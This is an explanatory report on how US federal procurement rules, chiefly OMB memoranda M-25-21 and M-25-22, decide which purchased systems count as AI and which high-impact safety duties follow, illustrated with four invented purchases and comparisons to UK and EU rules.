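# Which systems government procurement rules classify as AI, and which safety obligations follow

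## What does a buying rule decide when it calls a system AI?

In public procurement, government bodies buy goods, services and building works from outside suppliers. A growing share of the software they buy contains artificial intelligence (AI), from text prediction in an email program to chatbots that answer questions from the public. The US federal government, the UK and the EU have each written rules for such purchases. Where the rules apply, someone may have to test the product before signing, keep a person in charge of the system's output, tell the public that the system exists, or write an impact assessment (an analysis, made before use, of whom the system may harm and how to limit that harm).

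Each set of rules has its own definition of an AI system. Software outside that definition is exempt from the AI duties, however much harm it could do, although general laws on privacy, discrimination and security still apply. So officials must first decide whether a product counts as AI, often before they have seen it.

### How a public purchase runs

A US federal purchase begins when an agency works out what it needs and how to buy it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023). Officials research the market to learn what suppliers can offer. For a new contract worth more than $25,000, the agency normally posts a solicitation (an invitation to bid, called a tender in Europe) on a public website, stating what it wants, how it will compare offers and when they are due. Officials evaluate the offers and award the contract,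 usually to a single firm. They then administer the contract until it ends by paying invoices, checking performance and agreeing changes.

British buyers follow much the same sequence under different names. The Government Commercial Function's *Navigating the Procurement Pathway* divides it into plan, define, procure and manage. The Cabinet Office notes in its *Disclaimer* to the same website that buyers need not follow the stages in order unless legislation requires it. In the EU, public bodies buy under national laws that implement common EU directives, and they follow a similar path from need to tender to contract.

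Agencies buy plenty of software by a shorter route. An American official can pay for a small purchase with a government charge card (in 2023 the limit was generally $10,000) or place an order under an existing contract. Agencies can also order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of vendors that have already agreed terms with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts. Agencies often buy commercial AI through GSA's channels, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The terms GSA includes in the schedule contract, or leaves out, therefore affect many separate orders.

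AI duties attach to particular stages of a purchase. The main American instrument is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda bind federal agencies. While an agency is still defining its need, a team from several specialisms must list the likely risks and make an initial judgment of how consequential the system's uses will be. Market research should include demonstrations in conditions close to real use. Before choosing a winner, the agency must test the offers "to the greatest extent practicable". Similar qualifiers recur throughout the memorandum and give officials considerable discretion. After the award, the agency must monitor the system and should decide, where practicable, what would lead it to stop using the system.

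Classifying a system as AI is much more useful before the contract is signed, while the buyer can still ask for evidence, change the terms or walk away. But the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at which stage to do risk and impact assessments, because AI guidance is layered on top of older purchasing rules.

### Four decisions

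Anyone who applies one of these rules to a product makes four decisions, though the text of the rule may run them together.

The most basic question a buying rule settles is whether a product is AI. A definition can depend on how the software works, such as whether it learns from data, or on its intended purpose. It can also cover a larger product because one component is AI. The American, British and European definitions differ on these points.

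A product can meet the definition and still be excluded. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, along with components of national security systems and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing its job. If a consultancy's staff use a chatbot to draft a report for an agency, the sale of that report does not count as a purchase of AI under the memorandum. Agencies must still consider whether to make bidders disclose such use.

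Most AI rules reserve their heavier duties for systems that could do serious harm, so they need a test for identifying those systems. In US federal rules, the category is high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The EU AI Act's category is high-risk AI systems. A rule could also classify systems by how capable the underlying model is, regardless of how it is used.

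The last step is to work out which duties follow and who owes them. The buyer may owe an impact assessment and the vendor technical documents, while a subcontractor may owe nothing. Some duties apply to every AI purchase a rule covers. For example, M-25-22 requires contracts, whether or not the AI use is high-impact, to permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

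Wrongly deciding that a product is not AI, or that an exclusion covers it, is a more serious error than wrongly judging an AI system to be low-risk. A system misjudged as low-risk is still subject to the general duties, and a later review may correct the error. If officials treat the product as excluded or not AI, none of the AI duties apply, including the reviews at which someone might have noticed the mistake.

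### What sets a duty off

A trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, and a product trigger is a fact about the product itself. The embedded-product exclusion, for example, depends on whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. Officials can often settle both points from a catalogue and a demonstration, which makes product triggers easy to apply. The result also depends partly on how the vendor designs, bundles and describes the product.

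Use triggers depend on what the buyer does with the product. The same text classifier might sort a press office's mail or sort asylum applications, and only the second use affects anyone's rights, so a use trigger fits the harm much better. But use begins after purchase, sometimes long after, and can change over time. OMB's M-25-22 requires agencies to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses at the start and, when practicable, to tell bidders if a high-impact use is reasonably likely at any time during the contract. This helps with predictable uses but does little about ones nobody had in mind.

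A data trigger depends on what information passes through the system. The privacy duties in M-25-22 apply when an AI system handles federal information about identifiable people, even if the system belongs to a contractor. GSA's new contract clause for large language models (LLMs, which are trained on large amounts of text, generate text and can run chatbots and agents) combines a data trigger with a functional one. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), LLM functionality must be a material feature of the purchase, and government data must go into the LLM or come out of it. An Nvidia executive argued for this kind of test during GSA's consultation, writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Under such a test, a developer whose model never handles government data would have fewer obligations.

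Capability triggers apply to the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The EU AI Act, the clearest example, presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training computation only approximates what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before release. This type of trigger could catch a dangerous ability in a product bought for a harmless purpose, which a use trigger would miss. However, it does not detect when a less capable model is used to decide who gets a pension.

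One purchase can set off several triggers at once, or set off a new one halfway through the contract.

### How much force each instrument has

The rules come in legal forms of very different strength, and the form determines who has to obey.

| Instrument | Example | Whom it binds | How it reaches a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or EU regulation | EU AI Act | Whoever the text names | Directly, if the text names suppliers |
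| Procurement regulation | US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | Federal buyers | Through clauses that buyers must include |
| Executive memorandum | M-25-22 | Federal agencies | Through terms that the agency writes |
| Contract clause | GSA's LLM clause | The parties to the contract | Directly; subcontractors through flowdown, a duty to pass terms on |
| Policy note | UK procurement policy note | Public bodies within its scope | Through tender questions and contract terms |
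| Voluntary guidance | Official guides to buying AI | Nobody by itself | Only if a law or contract adopts it |

Even a statute may place no direct duty on vendors. The Advancing American AI Act, the basis for M-25-22, directs OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with federal AI guidance, so the immediate duty falls on OMB. The EU AI Act, by contrast, places duties on providers, who develop and market AI systems, and on deployers, who use them under their own authority. Those duties apply whether or not a purchase contract mentions them.

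M-25-22 uses "must" throughout, yet *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international policy catalogue, classes it as a guidance document. Both are accurate, because the memorandum binds executive branch agencies but does not directly bind companies. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. The reporting duties in M-25-21, the companion memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, also fall on agencies. They must report to OMB, and disclose publicly, any waiver for a high-impact system that does not comply, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

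The government is rewriting the FAR, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which would normally put such policy into contracts. Agencies began in 2025 with temporary deviations, which are authorised departures from the published text, and in June 2026 OMB (2026) announced the first of three packages of formal proposed rules. GSA is also overhauling its own supplement to the FAR through deviations, which may add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires (GSA, 2026). The LLM clause took this route. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the deviation is essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. A vendor that has signed a contract containing the clause must still comply with it in full.

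In Britain, the Cabinet Office also distinguishes procurement legislation, chiefly the Procurement Act 2023, from its procurement policy notes. It leaves each public body to confirm whether a note applies to a particular purchase. The notes are usually addressed to central government, so a local council may be free to ignore one that a ministry has to follow.

Voluntary guidance, such as a checklist, is the weakest form on its own, but it can become enforceable when a vendor signs a contract that includes it. For example, under the US Social Security Administration's regulation *When guidance documents are nonbinding*, the agency's guidance lacks the force of law unless a law expressly authorises it or a contract incorporates it.

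### How a buyer's duty reaches the vendor

When a procurement rule places a duty on the buyer, the vendor must help meet it only if the contract or a separate law requires the vendor to do so. For example, an agency that must write an impact assessment needs to know how the system was trained, where it fails and how it was tested, and usually only the vendor has those facts. OMB therefore advises agencies to require enough descriptive information from vendors to complete the assessment. An agency that forgets to do this must still complete the assessment, but the vendor only has to provide the information required by the contract or another law.

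Ordinary buying practice makes it easy to forget AI-specific terms. The most common federal route treats AI as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). For commercial products, the FAR generally steers agencies towards the terms customary in the market, which the vendor has often drafted. GSA's LLM clause addresses this by taking precedence over any conflicting commercial agreement.

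Some scholars think contracts are the wrong place to regulate AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, describes "regulation by contract" as flexible but profoundly inadequate. Another essay in Lawfare argues that contracts do little to restrain the government's own use of AI but put heavy pressure on suppliers, since the government's spending power can turn a voluntary framework into a condition of doing business. That pressure depends on how well the contracts are drafted, and it does not reach companies that do not sell to the government.

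### Four test purchases

Four invented purchases make these decisions concrete.

In Purchase A, a government department renews its licences for an office suite with a word processor, spreadsheet and email program, which the vendor also sells to businesses and households. Since the last renewal, the vendor has added an LLM-based writing assistant that drafts letters and summarises documents on request. The assistant has no separate price, and an administrator can switch it off. Most staff still use the suite to type, calculate and send email.

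Purchase B is a model that scores every new benefit claim for fraud. The supplier trained it on a benefits agency's records of past claims and adapted it to the agency's systems. Claims that score above a set threshold go to an investigator, and payment waits until the investigator makes a decision. Claimants never see the score.

Purchase C starts as a chatbot that answers questions from an agency's staff about internal procedures and helps them with drafting. The vendor built it on another company's frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A year later, under the same contract, the agency connects the chatbot to its case-management and email systems and lets it open cases, change records and send messages without a person approving each step. The underlying model stays the same.

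Purchase D is an eligibility calculator. Programmers have turned the legal conditions for a housing allowance into fixed instructions: if a household of a given size earns less than a set amount, it qualifies for a set payment. The program has learned nothing from data, and the same entries always produce the same answer. The agency pays or refuses according to the result, so thousands of households could lose their allowance because of a mistake in one line of code.

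## Which purchases count as AI under US federal rules?

A federal official has to read two statutes and two OMB memoranda together to decide whether a purchase counts as AI. The statutes define AI very broadly. OMB narrows the definitions, mainly by excluding software that only follows rules written by people and by giving agencies a test for ordinary commercial products that contain AI.

### The statutory definitions

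The basic definition is in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019, one of the annual laws in which Congress authorises military programmes. Congress wrote it for the Defense Department's own AI work, and later laws on civilian agencies borrowed it. It lists five things that artificial intelligence includes:

1. A system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that can learn from experience and improve as it meets more data.
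2. A system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
3. A system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, including neural networks and cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the structure of the mind).
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
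5. A system whose designers meant it to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting.

A product counts as AI if it fits any one of these descriptions, which overlap heavily. Some are easy to apply, since a vendor knows whether its software learned from data. Those that compare software with people are harder to apply. A clerk uses cognition to work out a tax bill, so a literal reader could conclude that an ordinary payroll program is AI.

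The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, contains the definition that matters most for purchasing. Under section 7223(4), an AI system is any data system, application, tool or other software that runs at least partly on machine learning or another form of AI. The machine learning may be "dynamic or static", which suggests that a model counts even if it stopped learning before delivery. AI may be the software's main purpose or one capability inside a larger system or business process. A records database with a search function that uses machine learning could therefore be an AI system.

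But the same definition excludes any common commercial product with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, because AI embedded in a product is usually also AI integrated into a larger system. The database's status depends on whether it is a common commercial product, and the definition gives only those two examples.

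### Software that only follows written rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB director's memorandum M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. It adopts the statutory definition in section 238(g) and adds technical notes on how agencies should read it. The definition covers all machine learning, including generative AI, and systems with any degree of autonomy, with or without human oversight. Agencies should consider no system "too simple to qualify", whatever the type of model, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) or the amount of training data. Both an LLM and a formula with five weights, fitted to past cases on an office computer, therefore count as AI.

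Another note excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules. Vought's example is robotic process automation, software that repeats the clicks and keystrokes an office worker would otherwise make. The definition also excludes systems that learn only by copying an observed practice exactly, such as a recorded macro.

Whether a program counts as AI depends more on where its rules came from than on how complicated they are. A short formula that a computer derived from data is AI, but a million lines of code that programmers wrote by hand are not. Officials can usually tell where a program's rules came from, but this has little to do with how much harm the program could do. The test also excludes some software that computer scientists have long called AI, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which consisted largely of rules that specialists had dictated.

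The word "only" limits the exclusion, because a rule-based system with one learned component no longer depends only on human-defined rules. M-25-21 does not necessarily apply to the whole system, though, because the memorandum covers functions that use or rely on AI, not the rest of the information system.

These notes apply "for the purposes of this memorandum", meaning M-25-21. M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum, takes its definition of an AI system from the 2022 Act and has no separate exclusion for rule-based software. A buyer who relies on the exclusion therefore has to take it from M-25-21. It makes sense to read the two memoranda together because OMB issued them on the same day and requires AI purchases to conform to M-25-21.

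### The test for common commercial products

OMB's embedded-product exclusion covers products that are widely available to the public and have substantial purposes besides AI. It does not cover products specialised or customised for an agency, or products with AI as a primary purpose.

M-25-22 gives only one example of the exclusion, the word processor from the statute. Common commercial word-processing software with embedded AI for tasks like suggesting text or correcting grammar would likely qualify, but word-processing software used primarily for its AI functions likely would not. OMB says "likely" in both cases, which leaves the decision to the agency.

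The memorandum does not specify what happens when a product meets only one of the two conditions, but it seems fairly clear that a product must meet both to be excluded. An AI-centred word processor loses the exclusion even if anyone can buy it, and a product built for one agency is hardly a "common commercial product", however many non-AI functions it has. M-25-22 therefore covers a subscription to a public chatbot, which is widely available but has AI as its main purpose.

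Products that combine AI with other functions are harder to classify. OMB distinguishes products that have substantial non-AI functions from products for which AI is "a primary purpose or functionality", but plenty of modern software fits both descriptions. A design program may have hundreds of ordinary drawing tools and an image generator that half its customers bought it for. The wording also shifts between what a product is for and what people use it for. An agency can establish the purpose from a catalogue, but it needs usage records to establish the use, and it has none for a new product.

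M-25-22 also does not define where one product ends and another begins. If officials treat an AI assistant as a feature of an office suite, the suite's typing and arithmetic functions help it qualify for the exclusion, but if they treat it as a separate product, it has no non-AI functions to help it qualify.

Availability can also be unclear. Agencies often buy a government edition of commercial software with extra security controls, and most large systems need some configuration before staff can use them. OMB does not say how much tailoring makes a common product a customised one. Specialist software is also hard to classify, because any hospital may be able to buy a particular patient-records system, but the general public would have no reason to.

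### What else M-25-22 leaves out

M-25-22 covers AI systems and services that federal agencies acquire, or that someone else acquires on their behalf. These agencies include executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulators, but not the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission or the government of the District of Columbia. M-25-22 also exempts intelligence agencies and AI bought as a component of a national security system.

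OMB also excludes five activities:

- making law or policy about the use of AI outside the agency
- examining an AI product because its provider is the target of an enforcement or national security action, or because a criminal suspect used it
- developing methods and standards for testing AI that the public or the whole government will use
- buying AI for basic, applied or experimental research
- incidental use of AI by a contractor while performing a contract

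The enforcement exclusion applies when an agency is studying a suspect product, but not when it uses that product to investigate somebody else.

The research exclusion does not cover work intended to develop particular AI applications within the agency. For example, if a weather agency bought machine-learning software to study how storms form, M-25-22 would not apply. The memorandum would apply if the agency bought the same software to develop a warning tool for its own forecasters.

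For contractors, the exclusion depends on whether the AI is optional. It applies if a firm that transcribes hearings for an agency chooses on its own to use speech recognition. It doesn't apply if the contract requires automated transcription, because the AI is then part of what the agency is buying. The memorandum doesn't address contracts that never mention AI but set a deadline or price that no firm could meet without it. OMB also doesn't explain how the exclusion fits with the memorandum's privacy duties, which extend to contractors' own AI.

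### Start dates and later changes

For new contracts, the cut-off of 30 September 2025 applies to the date of the solicitation, regardless of when the agency signs the contract. Older contracts come under M-25-22 when the agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. An agency that invited bids on 29 September and signed a contract the following spring would therefore not have to follow the memorandum until it exercised the first option. Federal contracts often run for a base year followed by several option years, so the memorandum already covers many older contracts.

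OMB does not appear to have replaced the two 2025 memoranda, which themselves rescinded earlier ones on the same subjects. The July version of the White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, includes no later memorandum whose title indicates that it amends or rescinds either. The list does include M-26-04 of December 2025, which adds separate requirements for LLMs.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

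On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The order does not change which technologies federal law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

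The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The AI industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the federal definition has no such threshold, so an email filter that learned to recognise spam would qualify.

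The order's use of section 9401(3) complicates matters for procurement officials because OMB's memoranda rely on section 238(g). Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces the text that the order borrows, which describes a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such systems use inputs to perceive an environment and turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis. Most machine-learning products would meet both definitions, but an unusual system could meet only one. Neither the order's definition nor section 238(g) itself contains OMB's express exclusion for human-defined rules.

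Wiley expects the new term to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents. A solicitation that requires disclosure of all "SI" would then need to state which definition it uses. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all. For now, an official applying M-25-22 should use the definition in the 2022 Act, regardless of what the vendor or agency calls the technology.

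Agencies are already mixing "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". The State Department extended the change in wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records as they were (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Giella found both terms on the department's page about its AI supply-chain initiative in December. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a vendor that sells to both California and the federal government will encounter both terms.

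The legal definition could still change. According to Dickey, the order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence and possibly revising existing references to AI. Only Congress can enact such a proposal.

### Classifying the four purchases

Assume that a civilian agency makes each purchase and that the solicitation or renewal falls after the cut-off date.

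| Purchase | Does it contain AI, as OMB reads the term? | Does the common-product exclusion apply? | Does M-25-22 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: office suite with writing assistant | Yes | Probably, but the test is unclear | Probably not |
| B: benefit fraud model | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: staff chatbot, later an agent | Yes | No | Yes, from the start |
| D: eligibility calculator | No | The question does not arise | No |

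The exclusion probably applies to Purchase A, because the suite is widely available and most staff use it for its non-AI functions. But the assistant drafts whole letters and summarises documents, which goes well beyond OMB's example of suggesting text and correcting grammar. If most staff came to rely on the assistant, an official could reasonably decide at the next renewal that AI had become a primary function. Neither the statute nor OMB gives a percentage of use, or any other measure, for deciding this.

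The exclusion would not necessarily exempt the agency from M-25-21, which covers AI that agencies use as well as AI they buy, and does not list common commercial products among its exclusions. If a caseworker relied on the assistant's summaries to decide claims, the memorandum's rules on high-impact AI could apply to that use. However, the agency would have bought the suite without the checks in M-25-22, so it might not have considered this.

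Purchase B clearly counts as AI because the supplier trained the model on past claims, adapted it to one agency's systems and sold it for its predictions. It would count even if the model were a simple statistical formula. Having an investigator review the high-scoring claims does not change the classification at this stage, because the definition includes systems under human oversight.

The chatbot in Purchase C is also AI from the first day. Because its primary purpose is answering questions, the exclusion would not apply even if the vendor sold an identical chatbot to the public. When the agency later lets it change records and send messages, the chatbot can do much more damage, but its classification stays the same because the definition covers both autonomous and non-autonomous systems. Timing could matter for an older contract, because M-25-22 applies to new solicitations and exercised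 options, and its start-date provision contains nothing about upgrades during a contract term. A chatbot bought in early 2025 could have gained its new powers months before the memorandum applied to the contract.

Purchase D falls outside the definition because programmers wrote every rule and the calculator learned nothing from data. Without OMB's note, this would be less certain, because deciding whether a household qualifies for an allowance is the sort of cognitive task that section 238(g) describes. Small changes to the product would alter the result. If the supplier used past decisions to fit even one of the thresholds, the calculator would no longer depend only on human-defined rules. If the supplier added a machine-learning tool to read income figures from scanned payslips, that tool would be AI, and the eligibility result would arguably rely on AI.

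The supplier might instead use an AI coding assistant to turn the legal conditions into software. The finished calculator would still run fixed instructions based on conditions set by legislators, but a model would have written the code, including any mistakes in how it expressed the law. OMB's note does not make clear whether such code counts as human-defined rules. The best argument for still excluding the calculator is that people set the conditions and checked the code against them. That argument is much weaker if nobody checked the code.

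## What must a US agency do when an AI purchase is high-impact?

Once officials decide that a product counts as AI, they have to ask what the agency will use it for, because OMB's main safety duties apply only to high-impact AI. Those duties come from M-25-21 and apply to systems an agency builds or buys. M-25-22 adds steps for purchases, so that the agency has the evidence and contract rights it needs by the time the system arrives.

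### The high-impact test

Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact when an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The effect must also be significant, material, binding or legal, and it must fall on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
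- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including information the government marks as sensitive or classified

M-25-22 repeats this definition in a footnote but writes "the primary basis" instead of "a principal basis". The difference matters when a decision has several principal bases, since only one basis can be primary. If an official refuses a loan after giving roughly equal weight to a model's credit score, a bank statement and an interview, the score is a principal basis for the refusal but not the primary one.

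The footnote states that the term has the meaning given in M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail. But a buyer who works only from M-25-22 could apply the narrower test and leave the high-impact terms out of the tender. The agency might then have no right to the vendor's evidence when it applied M-25-21. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's analysis, also uses the narrower wording, "the principal basis".

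### The presumption and how to rebut it

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several involve physical danger, including traffic control, industrial robots and hazardous chemicals. Others cover medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, and federal hiring and firing. The category for public benefits includes deciding applications, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud. A use that isn't on the list can still meet the definition of high-impact.

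To rebut the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" sends written documentation of the determination to the Chief AI Officer, the senior official each agency must appoint to oversee its AI. The official doesn't need the Chief AI Officer's permission, but the Chief AI Officer can overrule the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it.

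The wording weakens the presumption somewhat. The list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official could argue that a system without that role is not on the list and needs no written notice. But another part of M-25-21 treats the categories as automatically high-impact and requires documentation whenever an official concludes otherwise. This reading makes more sense, because under the first one officials would hardly ever have to write the notice.

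### Why human review is not enough

M-25-21 says AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" and can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. Adding a person who approves the output therefore does not take a system out of the category. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result. Officials have to work out how much a reviewer must do before the output is no longer a principal basis.

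The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted this standard in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM thinks AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the work. In OPM's view, the official's review supplies "the decision's own justification". OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. It believes agencies have read the standard too cautiously and wants them to use more AI in hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*.

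Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool that assesses and recommends job candidates will logically have a big influence on who is hired, yet can fall outside every safeguard. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler argued in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this line is much easier to draw. It would also cover many more systems.

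OPM's test is reasonable if the reviewer does everything it describes. But if a tool ranks 2,000 applicants and an official reads only the top 50 files, the other 1,950 people are rejected based on the ranking alone. Careful review also takes staff time, which some agencies no longer have. An Agriculture Department IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

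### The seven minimum practices

An agency must test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The tests should reflect the results the agency expects in real use, and the agency must plan how to reduce the risks. Vendors often don't share their code, models and training data. The agency can then query the system and study its answers, or send the vendor test cases and get the results back.

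The impact assessment has to cover:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether the data and model suit that purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harmful ones
- costs and expected savings
- when the agency will reassess the system, including after significant modifications

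When applicable, the agency must also describe what the data contain about classes protected by anti-discrimination law. M-25-21 replaced the Biden-era M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), M-24-10 explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, and M-25-21 doesn't repeat that requirement.

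An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the system, then looks for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. The seven practices require no other signature, and M-25-21 gives the reviewer no veto. Agencies must let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials accountable for the programme's results. Such officials know the programme well but may also be the keenest to get the system running.

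The other five practices continue while the system is in use. The agency must monitor the system through testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to catch harmful effects and changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it. Operators need regular training on the system so they can interpret and act on its output. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe. A person doesn't have to approve every output, and OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm.

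An agency must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". It can adapt an existing appeals process for this. However, none of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that AI contributed to a decision about them, and people who don't know this can hardly challenge the AI's output.

Finally, the agency must, where appropriate, let users and the public send feedback, and it must use that feedback in its decisions. OMB suggests surveys, public hearings and usability tests. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, on Schneier on Security, reports that in practice there is generally no public consultation.

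### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out when possible, and must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of users or months, so a pilot could run for a long time if the Chief AI Officer didn't object.

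A waiver releases a specific system from one or more practices. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, and only after a written risk assessment shows that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver or state publicly that it has none.

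Rebutting the presumption is much less work. A lower-ranking official can do it with one written notice, it needs no annual certification, and it exempts the system from all seven practices at once. An agency with a doubtful case therefore has a strong incentive to reclassify the system.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply and no exemption applies, the agency must safely stop using the AI function, but it can keep the rest of the software running. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices for their high-impact uses. Enforcement depends on OMB and the agencies, because M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. Someone harmed by a non-compliant system would have to challenge it under another law.

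### How the duties enter the contract

Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed AI systems for which agencies disclosed an origin. An agency's ability to carry out many of the minimum practices therefore depends on its contract with the vendor.

If an agency judges early on under M-25-22 that a system may have high-impact uses, it must tell vendors in the tender what documentation it will need from them. Besides testing the bids, officials should check them for new risks and anything that would make it difficult to comply with M-25-21. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses.

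M-25-22 is most specific about testing after the award. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, and vendors must provide the access and time this takes. For independent evaluations, OMB requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should have no access to them. A vendor that had seen the test data could tune its model to them, making it look more accurate than it is.

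This is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which lets agencies send test data to a vendor and collect the results. M-25-22 also lets vendors run the tests when that is most appropriate, provided that the agency oversees the testing closely and gets enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. A sensible agency would not reuse test cases it has sent to the vendor, and would hold others back for later tests.

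The rules on product changes are weaker. Agencies "should consider", where relevant, requiring the vendor to notify them before it adds AI features. OMB encourages but does not require contract terms under which a new version must meet performance standards before release, or under which the agency goes back to the old version if the new one fails. A vendor could therefore add a high-impact function to a product without breaching its contract, but the agency would still have to comply with M-25-21 if it used that function.

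The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Its findings show how these gaps arise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that the contract didn't allow the agency to require testing after the award. GSA bought maintenance-tracking software and received a chatbot it hadn't asked for. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for comparing bids because they lacked technical expertise.

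GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they aren't a representative sample. The agencies signed all the contracts before M-25-22 existed, so the contracts show why OMB wanted the new terms, but not whether agencies now use them. OMB gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to update their purchasing policies to comply with M-25-22, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). All four agencies told GAO they weren't ready to share lessons from past AI purchases, because their own policies didn't require them to collect any.

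### What agencies have reported

Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. OMB released the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It listed 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, agencies had marked 351 uses, or 16.5%, as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the categories that "high-impact" replaced. The share fell partly because NASA began listing research projects. Its list grew from 18 uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

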